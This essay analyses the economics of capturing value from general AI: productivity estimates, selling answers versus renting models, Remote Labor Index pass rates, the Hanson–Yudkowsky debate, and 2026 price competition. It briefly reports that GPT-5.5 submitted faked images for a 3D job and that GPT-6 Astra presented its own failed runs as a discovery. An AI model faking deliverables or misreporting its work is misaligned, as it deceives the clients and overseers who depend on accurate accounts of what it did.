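In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, estimated how much AI would raise productivity in the tasks that people already do. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of the economy's tasks, and estimated that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of a task's labour cost, or about 14.4% of its total cost once he allowed for equipment and other inputs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

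Karger and colleagues put this at about 0.07 percentage points a year. Companies would also invest more, so total output would rise a little further. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Acemoglu's range as 0.93% to 1.16% over ten years, or up to 1.56% with a large investment boom. It compares this with a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption would raise world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year, after ten years.

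Acemoglu was valuing a more limited tool, but his formula can also be applied to a general problem solver. Suppose the machine can do half of all tasks and save 90% of their labour cost. Labour makes up about 55% of costs, so the machine saves about half the cost of each of those tasks, or a quarter of all costs. For the United States that is about $7.5 trillion a year, which is the wage-bill estimate minus the machine's running costs. The method therefore gives a much larger value for a general machine than for a limited tool, but neither value includes new products, faster science or slow harms. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that such calculations ignore AI's gradual effects on the knowledge that people share.

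Work that stays scarce can limit total output, which is a more general reason for caution. Suppose every product needs mental and physical work in fixed proportions, and people spend half their hours on each. If a machine does the mental half for nothing and everybody moves to physical work, output doubles but then stops rising, however clever the machine becomes. For output to rise tenfold, people would have to be spending 90% of their hours on mental work to begin with, which is why Russell's figure depends so heavily on robots.

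Computers offer some evidence that this happens. Slides by the Stanford economist Charles Jones show that the share of American income going to computers has stayed at two or three percent since 1985, even though computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful (Jones (2025)). If computers had been able to take over one job after another, their share should have grown. Jones reads this steady share as consistent with "bottlenecks and weak links".

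Cunningham replies that if a bottleneck still needs people, the world does not yet have AGI, which he defines as able to do every task, including physical ones. That is true in his model and in Restrepo's. But a company could build a machine that did all mental work years before anyone could supply enough capable robots, and during those years the bottlenecks would limit the machine's value.

### What the machine can do, and what that is worth

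People can agree about when AGI will arrive but disagree about its value, or the reverse. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* gives very low odds of arrival by that date, yet accepts that such a machine could easily raise world output tenfold or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "economic skeptics", some of whom expect rapid technical progress but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

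Karger and colleagues designed a survey to measure the two kinds of disagreement separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Each person forecast the American economy once using their own expectations about AI and once assuming that AI would progress at a given speed. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

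The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Based on their own expectations about AI, they forecast growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was 3.5%, with a typical range from 1% to 7%. The AI experts' median was 5.3%. No group forecast growth close to the 30% that some writers have discussed.

The economists explained that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars would offset some of the gains. A few pointed to social unrest or worse.

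Even these forecasts imply a large gain. In them, American output in 2050 is $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion otherwise, a difference of $11 trillion a year. If the gap grows evenly until 2050 and then stays the same, its present value at 5% is about $130 trillion for the United States alone. That is a hundredth of Russell's figure, but more than the $100 trillion in the payoff example.

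Karger and colleagues then asked why the long-run forecasts differed. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their finding that disagreement about what AI will be able to do accounts for only 5.2% of the variance. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about the economic effects of the same scenario. Evidence about how an economy absorbs AI's abilities is therefore more useful for estimating V than another forecast of those abilities.

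That conclusion may be a little too strong. Two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may still picture different machines, especially by 2050, twenty years after the description ends. One may imagine a few expensive robots and the other a billion cheap ones. The survey counts an ability as achieved once a machine is as cheap and reliable as a person, and a machine that costs as much as a person saves no wages. Cunningham finds the forecasts puzzlingly low for a scenario so close to his own idea of AGI, and wonders how much of the dispute is about definitions. The main estimates do rise with the power of the machine, though the forecasts for similar machines still differ widely:

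| Estimate | What the AI can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks, more cheaply | Productivity up 0.66% in ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | Assist workers throughout the economy | World output up 7% in ten years |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | Growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | Surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | Growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s |
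| Sytsma | Replace any worker, limited by hardware | Median growth of 4.6% a year to 2045 |
| Cunningham | Replace any worker, with labour doubling yearly | Growth of about 60% in the first year, then faster |

### When prices fall

All these estimates are in money, which is a poor guide to benefit when prices collapse. Suppose a family buys three hours of legal advice a year at $200 an hour. A machine then offers equally good advice for $2 an hour, and the family uses 60 hours a year. Sales of legal advice to the family fall by $480, from $600 to $120. But the family saves $594 on the three hours it used to buy. If it would have paid an average of $20 an hour for the other 57, it gains another $1,026, so its welfare rises by $1,620 in total.

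Statisticians correct output for falling prices, but they do it poorly when a product is new or free. Measured output can also overstate gains. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that output rises when people start paying a company for something their household or community used to provide, even if nobody is better off.

The family's gain is part of the machine's total value, but an investor can only be repaid out of the $120. Computers may have followed the same pattern. People have far more computing power than they had in 1985, but the companies that sell it still receive about the same small share of the economy.

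## What would the owner sell: answers, narrow tools or the use of the general machine?

The owner of a machine that gives a family legal advice at $2 an hour could sell the family a written answer to its question, a program that only does family law, or time on the general machine. The owner could instead use the machine to run a law firm that undercuts all the others. The choice affects who checks the work, who pays when it is wrong, and how easily customers can copy what they bought.

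### Selling answers

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. Suppose a machine finds a way of running an oil refinery that would save the operator $10 million. A vague description from the machine's owner would give the operator no reason to believe the method works, but an exact one would let the operator use it without paying.

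Arrow suggested that buyers might value information by what similar information had been worth on average in the past. If one in ten such offers has been worth $10 million and the rest nothing, a sensible buyer will pay at most $1 million for the next one, even if it turns out to be worth $10 million. A seller whose answers had been right eight times out of ten could charge up to $8 million. The owner of a reliable machine could therefore earn money by selling answers, but would first have to build up a record, probably by giving some answers away.

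Copying makes the problem worse, because anyone who buys the method can pass it on at almost no cost, and the owner may manage to sell it only once. A patent helps, but Arrow thought the law could protect only part of the value. In his example, somebody discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. The discoverer might charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, but other inventors will also use the discovery when they start testing chemically related metals. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a product often reveals how it was made. The owner could keep the method secret and be the only one to use it, but may be worse at using it than other firms, as an AI company with engine drawings and no factory would be.

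Mathematical theorems are harder still to sell, because patent law generally excludes them. Between October and December 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic published, free of charge, proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), describes another OpenAI proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method is likely to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper settling the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence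 solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

It is hard to see who would have paid much for these. Engineers can use the Unique Games proof to learn which improvements to stop looking for, which saves them some effort but gives them nothing to build. Even a faster algorithm can be worth very little. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) develops a proof by an internal Anthropic model about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that removes about 1.6% of the steps, and a little extra work in each step would cancel the gain.

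Prizes avoid Arrow's paradox because the sponsor sets the price before anyone has seen the answer. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. All seven prizes together would have paid for less than a thousandth of a new aircraft engine programme.

The developers probably gain more from these proofs as advertising. A company thinking of renting a machine also has trouble judging what it is buying, and a proof of a famous conjecture is a very good free sample. Anyone can run OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture through Lean, a program that checks every step. Proofs also give the developers a hard test of their machines, and may help them recruit mathematicians and win over universities.

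Some answers would sell for a high price because nobody else has them. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers, and one of them describes a new attack. An intelligence agency might have paid a lot for a secret attack, though The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) suggests that this one was not yet worth much. By publishing the attack, Anthropic gave up any such sale and let cryptographers confirm that it does not break the main American standards.

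The simplest way to sell an answer is to have the customer ask the question and pay before the work begins, which amounts to renting out the machine.

### Selling narrow tools

The owner could instead have the machine build products that each do one job, such as translating contracts or reading X-rays. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected AI to develop mainly along these lines. Customers want services such as driving a car, caring for a patient or designing a spacecraft, and none of these needs every ability a machine could have. Since customers would keep wanting new services, developers would automate the work of creating them, from defining what a service should do to testing and improving it. In time the services would together cover everything an AGI could do, including developing more services.

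Drexler was arguing against a picture of AGI as one opaque agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals. Such an agent would combine all the services, and the means of developing new ones, in a single system, and he could not see what a customer would gain from that. With separate services, a buyer can test each one, compare rival suppliers, and have one system check another's work. He concluded that the practical incentives for building AGI agents were "surprisingly weak", though he expected somebody to build one anyway unless others prevented it, because so many people want to.

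At about the same time, sceptics argued more bluntly that the world already had 7.7 billion general intelligences, most of whom would work for less than $2 an hour, and that nobody was complaining of a shortage. They said tools are useful because they are good at one job, and compared a machine that could do everything to a hammer that doubled as a teaspoon. Bowden's joke about "the usual method" made the same argument without the wage figures.

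Since then, the market has mostly moved toward general models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a single model helped engineers migrate large software systems, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. An engineer in 2019 would probably have expected to need a different program for each task.

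Development costs explain much of this. Suppose a narrow tool costs $50 million to develop and there are 1,000 kinds of mental work to automate. Separate tools for all of them would cost $50 billion, and nobody would build one for a job whose whole market is worth $10 million. A general model that costs $5 billion to train averages $5 million per kind of work and covers the small markets too.

A general model might also be able to do the new jobs that displaced workers retrain for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not follow them into other work.

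Drexler was right about several other things. Developers usually finish training a model before they sell it and develop the next version separately, much as he described. Customers still mostly ask for bounded jobs. Specialised models also still exist, as Codreanu and colleagues' inventory of scientific models shows.

Price also leaves some room for smaller tools. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) advises companies to send each task to a cheap, fast model first and to call the expensive one only when that fails. But the cheap model can be a general one too.

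A seller can also make a narrower product by restricting a general one. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations doing approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The two products cost the same, but Mythos customers may use abilities that Fable's safeguards block.

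### Renting the machine

Renting avoids much of Arrow's problem. The customer brings the question, and the answer is often useless to anyone else. The owner keeps the machine's trained parameters, so customers can't run their own copies. The owner still has to decide whether to charge for the machine's time, for a period of access or for finished work.

Most developers let customers pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million that it writes. Customers can pay double for answers that arrive up to 2.5 times as fast. O'Shei, using measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes per task on a set of nine tests, at an average cost of $26.54. It wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor.

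A customer who pays by the token pays the same for a wrong answer as for a right one of the same length. Arrow described a similar problem with military contracts that pay a supplier's costs plus a fee. Such contracts spare the supplier a risk it could not bear, but they also weaken its reasons to economise. Competition limits how far a developer can exploit token pricing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and describes an industry in the middle of price wars.

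A subscription gives the customer a predictable bill but exposes the owner to heavy users. A customer who paid $20 a month and set the machine a single task of the kind O'Shei describes would have used $26.54 worth of it at list price. The owner has to limit use, offer subscribers a cheaper model, or count on most of them using it little.

A customer who pays only for finished work takes the least risk. Whether the owner can afford to sell on those terms depends on how often clients would accept the machine's work. Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index to measure this. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in 23 categories such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each project includes the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed, and a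 professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The judges agreed 94% of the time, partly because most of the early work was plainly unacceptable.

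In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of the projects. It earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Almost half of all the agents' submissions were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Agents handed in files that would not open, videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and pictures of a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. They did well on some projects involving sound editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

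By July 2026 the best rate was 16.1%, for Fable 5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on an update from the Center for AI Safety. The centre had also improved the working method by adding a second agent, which opened the files, compared them with the instructions as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for correction until it passed or the budget ran out. Drexler had recommended this kind of independent checking, though here general models did both jobs. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

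In November Anthropic published a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

These rates imply a limit on what a client should pay to let the machine try a job. Suppose a freelancer would charge $200 for the job, and checking the machine's work costs $15, or a quarter of an hour for someone paid $60 an hour. (The Index's judges took 11.4 minutes on average.) If the machine fails, the client hires the freelancer.

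| Best agent | Automation rate | Average saving on the freelancer's fee | Most the client should pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $5.00 | Nothing |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% | $32.20 | $17.20 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $82.60 | $67.60 |

In October 2025 the client would have lost money even if the attempt had been free, because checking the work cost more than the occasional success was worth. If an attempt by Fable 5.2 costs $26.54, as in O'Shei's tests, the client now saves about $41 on a $200 job. If it costs $150, the spending limit for Fable 5 in July, the client loses heavily on a $200 job and should try the machine only on more expensive jobs, where it may fail more often.

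The same calculation shows why customers might pay extra for the best model. At a 21% pass rate, an attempt is worth at most $27 to the client. Fable 5.2 passes about twice as often, but its attempts are worth two and a half times as much, because the client has to pay for checking whichever model it uses.

It also answers the argument about cheap human labour. By O'Shei's figures, Fable 5.2 costs about $35 an hour, while the freelancers in the Index averaged about $22 an hour. But clients pay for the finished job, so a machine that needs 45 minutes can easily cost less than a person who needs eleven hours.

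An owner who sold finished work at $200 a job would receive an average of $82.60 per attempt and would have to bear the cost of failed attempts. A large developer can bear that cost more easily than most of its customers. Arrow observed that a corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurance company, and a machine that attempts a million jobs a month will have a fairly steady success rate. But the owner and the client still have to agree on what counts as success. A dishonest client could reject good work and keep the files, which is another example of Arrow's paradox.

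The machine's work can also be misleading. In the July round, 新智元 reports, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images for a 3D modelling job, and the judges could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself. The centre tried using AI judges to save money, but they overrated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold, so for now someone still has to pay people to check the work.

Mazeika and colleagues left much of what clients buy out of the Index, including work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), work done in a team (such as project management) and work whose results take time to appear. A score of 41.3% therefore means that the machine can do a large minority of self-contained jobs with clear instructions well enough to sell, which is far less than replacing 41.3% of workers.

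Work inside a company is harder to hand over to AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models some of the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It reported these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including newer ones, and none met the employee standard.

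Customers will pay for a machine's work only as help while an employee still has to find and fix its mistakes. Once the work is good enough to accept, they can save the employee's time as well. One of Epoch's tasks, drawing basic charts, had already reached this point. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A small improvement in a machine can therefore greatly increase what customers will pay, if it makes the machine's work acceptable on many tasks at once.

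The customers who will pay most for the best machine are in a few fields. Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis designed a test around the fields they consider most valuable for frontier models. These include chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, software, trading and the improvement of AI itself. An owner could profit from trading and from improving AI without any customers.

### Keeping the machine

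*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from 2008 in which the two argued about a company that keeps its best work to itself. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, imagined a business plan from a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The firm plans to spend millions of dollars improving them. It will sell a few minor patents along the way but use the main improvements only to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will stop when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

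Hanson pointed out that with so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. In the payoff example, where the machine is worth $100 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of keeping half of that is worth $50 million, or about $19 million if the payoff is ten years away and discounted at 10% a year. He then asked what evidence could convince an investor that UberTool had even that much of a chance. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

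The nearest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals working versions of the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. Yet his team never became much more productive than others, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

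Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software, because most tools depend on a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of people who make and use the tools. If he was right, a firm that refuses to sell loses income and also the help of customers, who would have found faults and thought of new uses.

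Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the theory of AI, agreed that Engelbart would have failed but gave a different reason. Engelbart's software made it easier to type, move and organise text, but it didn't help with the hard part of the work, which people did in their heads. A toolmaker who thinks typing is ten times as large a part of writing as it is might expect a 20% improvement and get 2%. That gain then helps to produce an even smaller one, and the process soon dies out.

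Yudkowsky also observed that a small team creates little of its own progress. If a team's productivity rises by 50%, and that leads to a further 10% and then 1%, the team ends up about 67% more productive. That is not enough to win a race against an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. If the team creates only 1% of the advances it uses, making its own work 50% better speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Such a firm can either give its own people a small advantage or sell the same advantage to everyone.

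But Yudkowsky argued that if the tool "was itself a mind", it could take over more and more of the work that outsiders now do, and each improvement would help produce the next. The general models of 2026 meet that condition better than anything Engelbart had, since they can write programs and find proofs. They still depend on other companies for chips and electricity, and Yudkowsky thought this dependence would hold back any firm trying to pull ahead on its own. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in the plan would not act that way.

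An owner can rent out some of the machine's time and keep the rest for its own projects. A profit-seeking owner will keep any hour that is worth more to those projects than the rent. In the payoff example, bringing superintelligence forward by a year was worth about $15 billion, or about $40 million a day, to a builder who would keep 2% of its value. At about $35 an hour, $40 million would rent Fable 5.2 for more than a million hours. If using those hours internally brought the date forward by more than a day, the builder would do better to keep them than to rent them out.

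Developers already hold back some of their best models. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use one Mythos model because it considered the model too disruptive for wider use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It released a public version with safeguards less than three months later. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that three days after the release, American officials made Anthropic withdraw the model because they had learned of a way round its safeguards. American export controls also cut short the July round of the Remote Labor Index, after Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects.

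Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The stated reason is safety, whereas UberTool kept its tools secret to get ahead. The commercial effect could be similar, because a developer may still be using a model that the public can't rent. An internal Anthropic model produced the 3SUM proof, and another found the results on lattice cryptography.

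Some outsiders get access too. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, proved a well-known conjecture about quantum computers with a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, whereas UberTool would have started immediately.

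## How much of the value would the first builder keep, and for how long?

Even if a developer keeps its best model to itself, rivals are working on similar ones. The first builder's earnings therefore depend on the share of the value it takes at the start and on how fast that share shrinks once rivals have something comparable. In 2004, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated both for the American economy. He concluded that innovators had kept about 2% of what their innovations were worth, which is the source of the low share in the payoff example.

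### What innovators kept in the past

When an invention cuts costs, the more of the gain innovators keep, the less prices fall and the more profits rise. Nordhaus therefore looked at how prices and profits moved as productivity rose in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Prices fell nearly as far as costs. He estimated that innovators took about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

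For an innovation that is worth the same amount every year, the two numbers combine like this:

**share kept = initial share × r ÷ (r + f)**

Here r is the discount rate and f is the fraction of its remaining share that the innovator loses each year. An initial share of 7%, a yearly loss of 20% and a discount rate of 10% give 2.3%, close to the 2.2% that Nordhaus reported. Other combinations give very different results:

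| Initial share | Loses nothing | Loses 20% a year | Loses 50% a year | Loses 80% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

A builder would keep half of the machine's value only if it started with half and never lost any of it. If it started with half but lost a fifth of its share each year, it would keep 17% of the value, and its payoff in the ten-year example would fall from $3.9 trillion to $1.3 trillion. If the machine becomes more valuable over time, as most estimates of AGI's value imply, a shrinking share costs the builder even more, because more of the value comes in later years, when its share is smaller.

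Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the benefits. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold cheaply might expect to get rich at the old price of gold, but gold would cost little more than lead once other people learned the method.

An AI developer may keep less than 2% of the value. Nordhaus measured the profits of all businesses, including imitators, so the first firm to introduce an innovation got only part of them. Customers can also switch AI models far more easily than an airline can change engines, and a rival can train its own model on a leading model's answers.

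The first builder could also keep more than 2%. That figure is an average, and some inventions, such as patented drugs, earn their owners much more. A developer can rent out its machine without handing it over, so rivals can't take it apart. Above all, a general problem solver might invent its own successor, which none of the innovations in Nordhaus's data could do. Its owner could then release something better each time rivals caught up.

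### What lets the best competitor pull ahead

Robin Hanson listed the conditions that decide such contests in "Friendliness Factors", one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked how much better the best product would be than the second best, the average and the worst. He was interested in everyone else's safety, because people have more reason to worry about a competitor's intentions if it is likely to end up far ahead of the others.

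| Hanson's factor | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|
| Competitors have unequal resources | Wider |
| Past wins make the next win easier | Wider |
| Something valuable is cheap to seize and defend | Wider, for whoever seizes it first |
| There are many competitors | Narrower over the second best, wider over the average |
| Competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares results | Wider |
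| Quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones | Wider |
| Firms need supplies from one another | Narrower, since suppliers share the winner's gains |
| Information leaks | Narrower |
| Firms share standards | Narrower, since leaks are easier to use |
| Laws prevent sharing | Wider |
| Authorities limit how much a few firms can win | Narrower |
| Firms own parts of each other or share values | Firms mind a wide margin less, but also share more information |
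| There are many niches | More competitors survive |
| Demand depends heavily on quality | A small margin in quality becomes a large one in sales |
| Users want whatever other users have | Wider, even if the product is no better |

Hanson thought the advantage of being first had varied widely in history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller advantages over others. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming much easier to copy, and took this as a good sign for the future.

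Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the title because he uses "friendly" to describe an AI's values, and a machine far more powerful than any other could still be friendly. He accepted the factors and suggested more, many of which Hanson added. He suggested that competitors vary more if their designs differ more, and that they are more likely to share information if they expect steady returns than if each is trying to be "first to reach the Holy Grail". A successful competitor may also split into several independent ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that any number of people can use the same design, but an AI that took over the world's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them.

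Yudkowsky gave most weight to what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next effort. He thought Engelbart's laboratory had lacked it. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and saw no reason why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than teams of human toolmakers do.

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, doubted that information was leaking more easily than before. The reader wrote that Google had not published its method for ranking web pages and that nobody outside James Simons's investment firm knew how it traded. Both companies ran their methods on their own computers and sold only the results, as most frontier developers do with their models.

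### The leaders of 2026

So far, no developer has stayed far ahead for long. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google led Anthropic by four points on a widely used index that combines ten tests. By early September, Google's best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google had not released the flagship model that its chief executive had promised for June.

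Google caught up before the end of the month. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives its new model 53 points, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 more than Google's previous large model. By 18 November Google had released four models in seven weeks, and the latest ranked third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). (Scores from different months don't compare. GPT-6 Astra had 61 points at the start of September and 53 at the end.)

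Argon's release also set off price competition. Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by dividing the cost of running a model through its whole index by the number of tasks. Argon cost $1.99 per task against $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, but only because Google was charging half its normal price. In November Google cut its list prices too. Its new model, Gemini 4 Neon, costs a quarter less per token than its predecessor, and $6.44 per task on the index. On coding tasks Neon scored 59 points at $6.86 per task, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 58, at $15.47 and $12.61. A customer who trusted those scores would have no reason to pay Anthropic about twice as much.

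Developers can still charge more for new models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for that model as for its predecessor. But the model used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task hardly changed. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all raised per-token prices for their newer models.

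Prices fall quickly for customers who are content with last year's level of ability. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months. Even the slow end, tenfold in eighteen months, is a drop of 78% a year. The developer's costs also fall, so its profit need not shrink at that rate. If it did, an initial share of 7% would come to only 0.8% in the end. A developer can avoid this only by continually replacing its models with better ones, which means continuing to pay for research.

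Open-weight models speed up the fall in prices, because anyone with enough hardware can run them and undercut other sellers. In February the Chinese model GLM-5, the best open-weight model that The Decoder lists, scored 50. That was seven points behind Google but only one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about two months old. In August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with only 27 billion parameters, "truly astonishing". He thought a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash might be the best value available, at $0.27 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which came out the following month, cost $50 for the same amount, about 185 times as much.

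Several of Hanson's factors clearly apply here. There are many competitors. Information leaks because researchers change employers and any customer can study a model's answers. There are also several niches. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on Kan and colleagues' test of high-value work but did badly at software engineering. The same group called Neon "still overrated", so Neon's prices may look better relative to its score on a general index than to its performance on the work that pays best.

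Clients' sensitivity to quality would help the first builder keep more of the value. On the Remote Labor Index, a model that passed twice as often was worth two and a half times as much per attempt to the client. A rival that is a few points behind on a general test may be much further behind on a job where one mistake ruins the result. The first builder would keep the largest share of the value on such jobs and the smallest on tasks that the next five models can also do.

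### Graylin's case against a windfall

Alvin Wang Graylin argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that the first laboratory to reach AGI will collect far less than its investors imagine. He has worked in AI, chips, telecoms and computer security for 35 years, founded four companies that use AI, and invested in more than a hundred. He now studies the economics of AI at Stanford. He describes himself as a beneficiary of the boom, and he ends the essay by recommending his own plan for an economy of abundance.

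Graylin says that many laboratory heads and investors privately equate the prize with the pay of all white-collar workers, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. The American figure is slightly above the earlier estimate of $8.3 trillion, which covered mental work in all jobs, not only white-collar ones. His public example is a filing in which SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, claims a possible market of $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. Since the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and computing, Graylin infers that the remaining $17 trillion or so of the business share must come from replacing workers.

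He argues that competition will shift that money first to the companies that use AI, as savings, and then to their customers. He draws on a study of 51 companies, which he wrote with Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson. Companies that let AI agents work alone and refer only difficult cases to people had a median productivity gain of 71%, compared with 30% for those that required people to approve the work. The study concluded that "the difference was never the AI model". That fits the view that complementary assets are important, but the study covered only successful deployments, so it can't show how often a weaker model would have failed.

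Graylin expects Chinese developers to push prices down further, because they give their models away to win customers for their cloud services and allies for their government. Graylin also expects demand to level off. People use more AI as it gets cheaper, but their attention is limited. Energy use per person in rich countries similarly stopped rising once people had enough. Laboratories would then face falling prices while each new model cost more to train.

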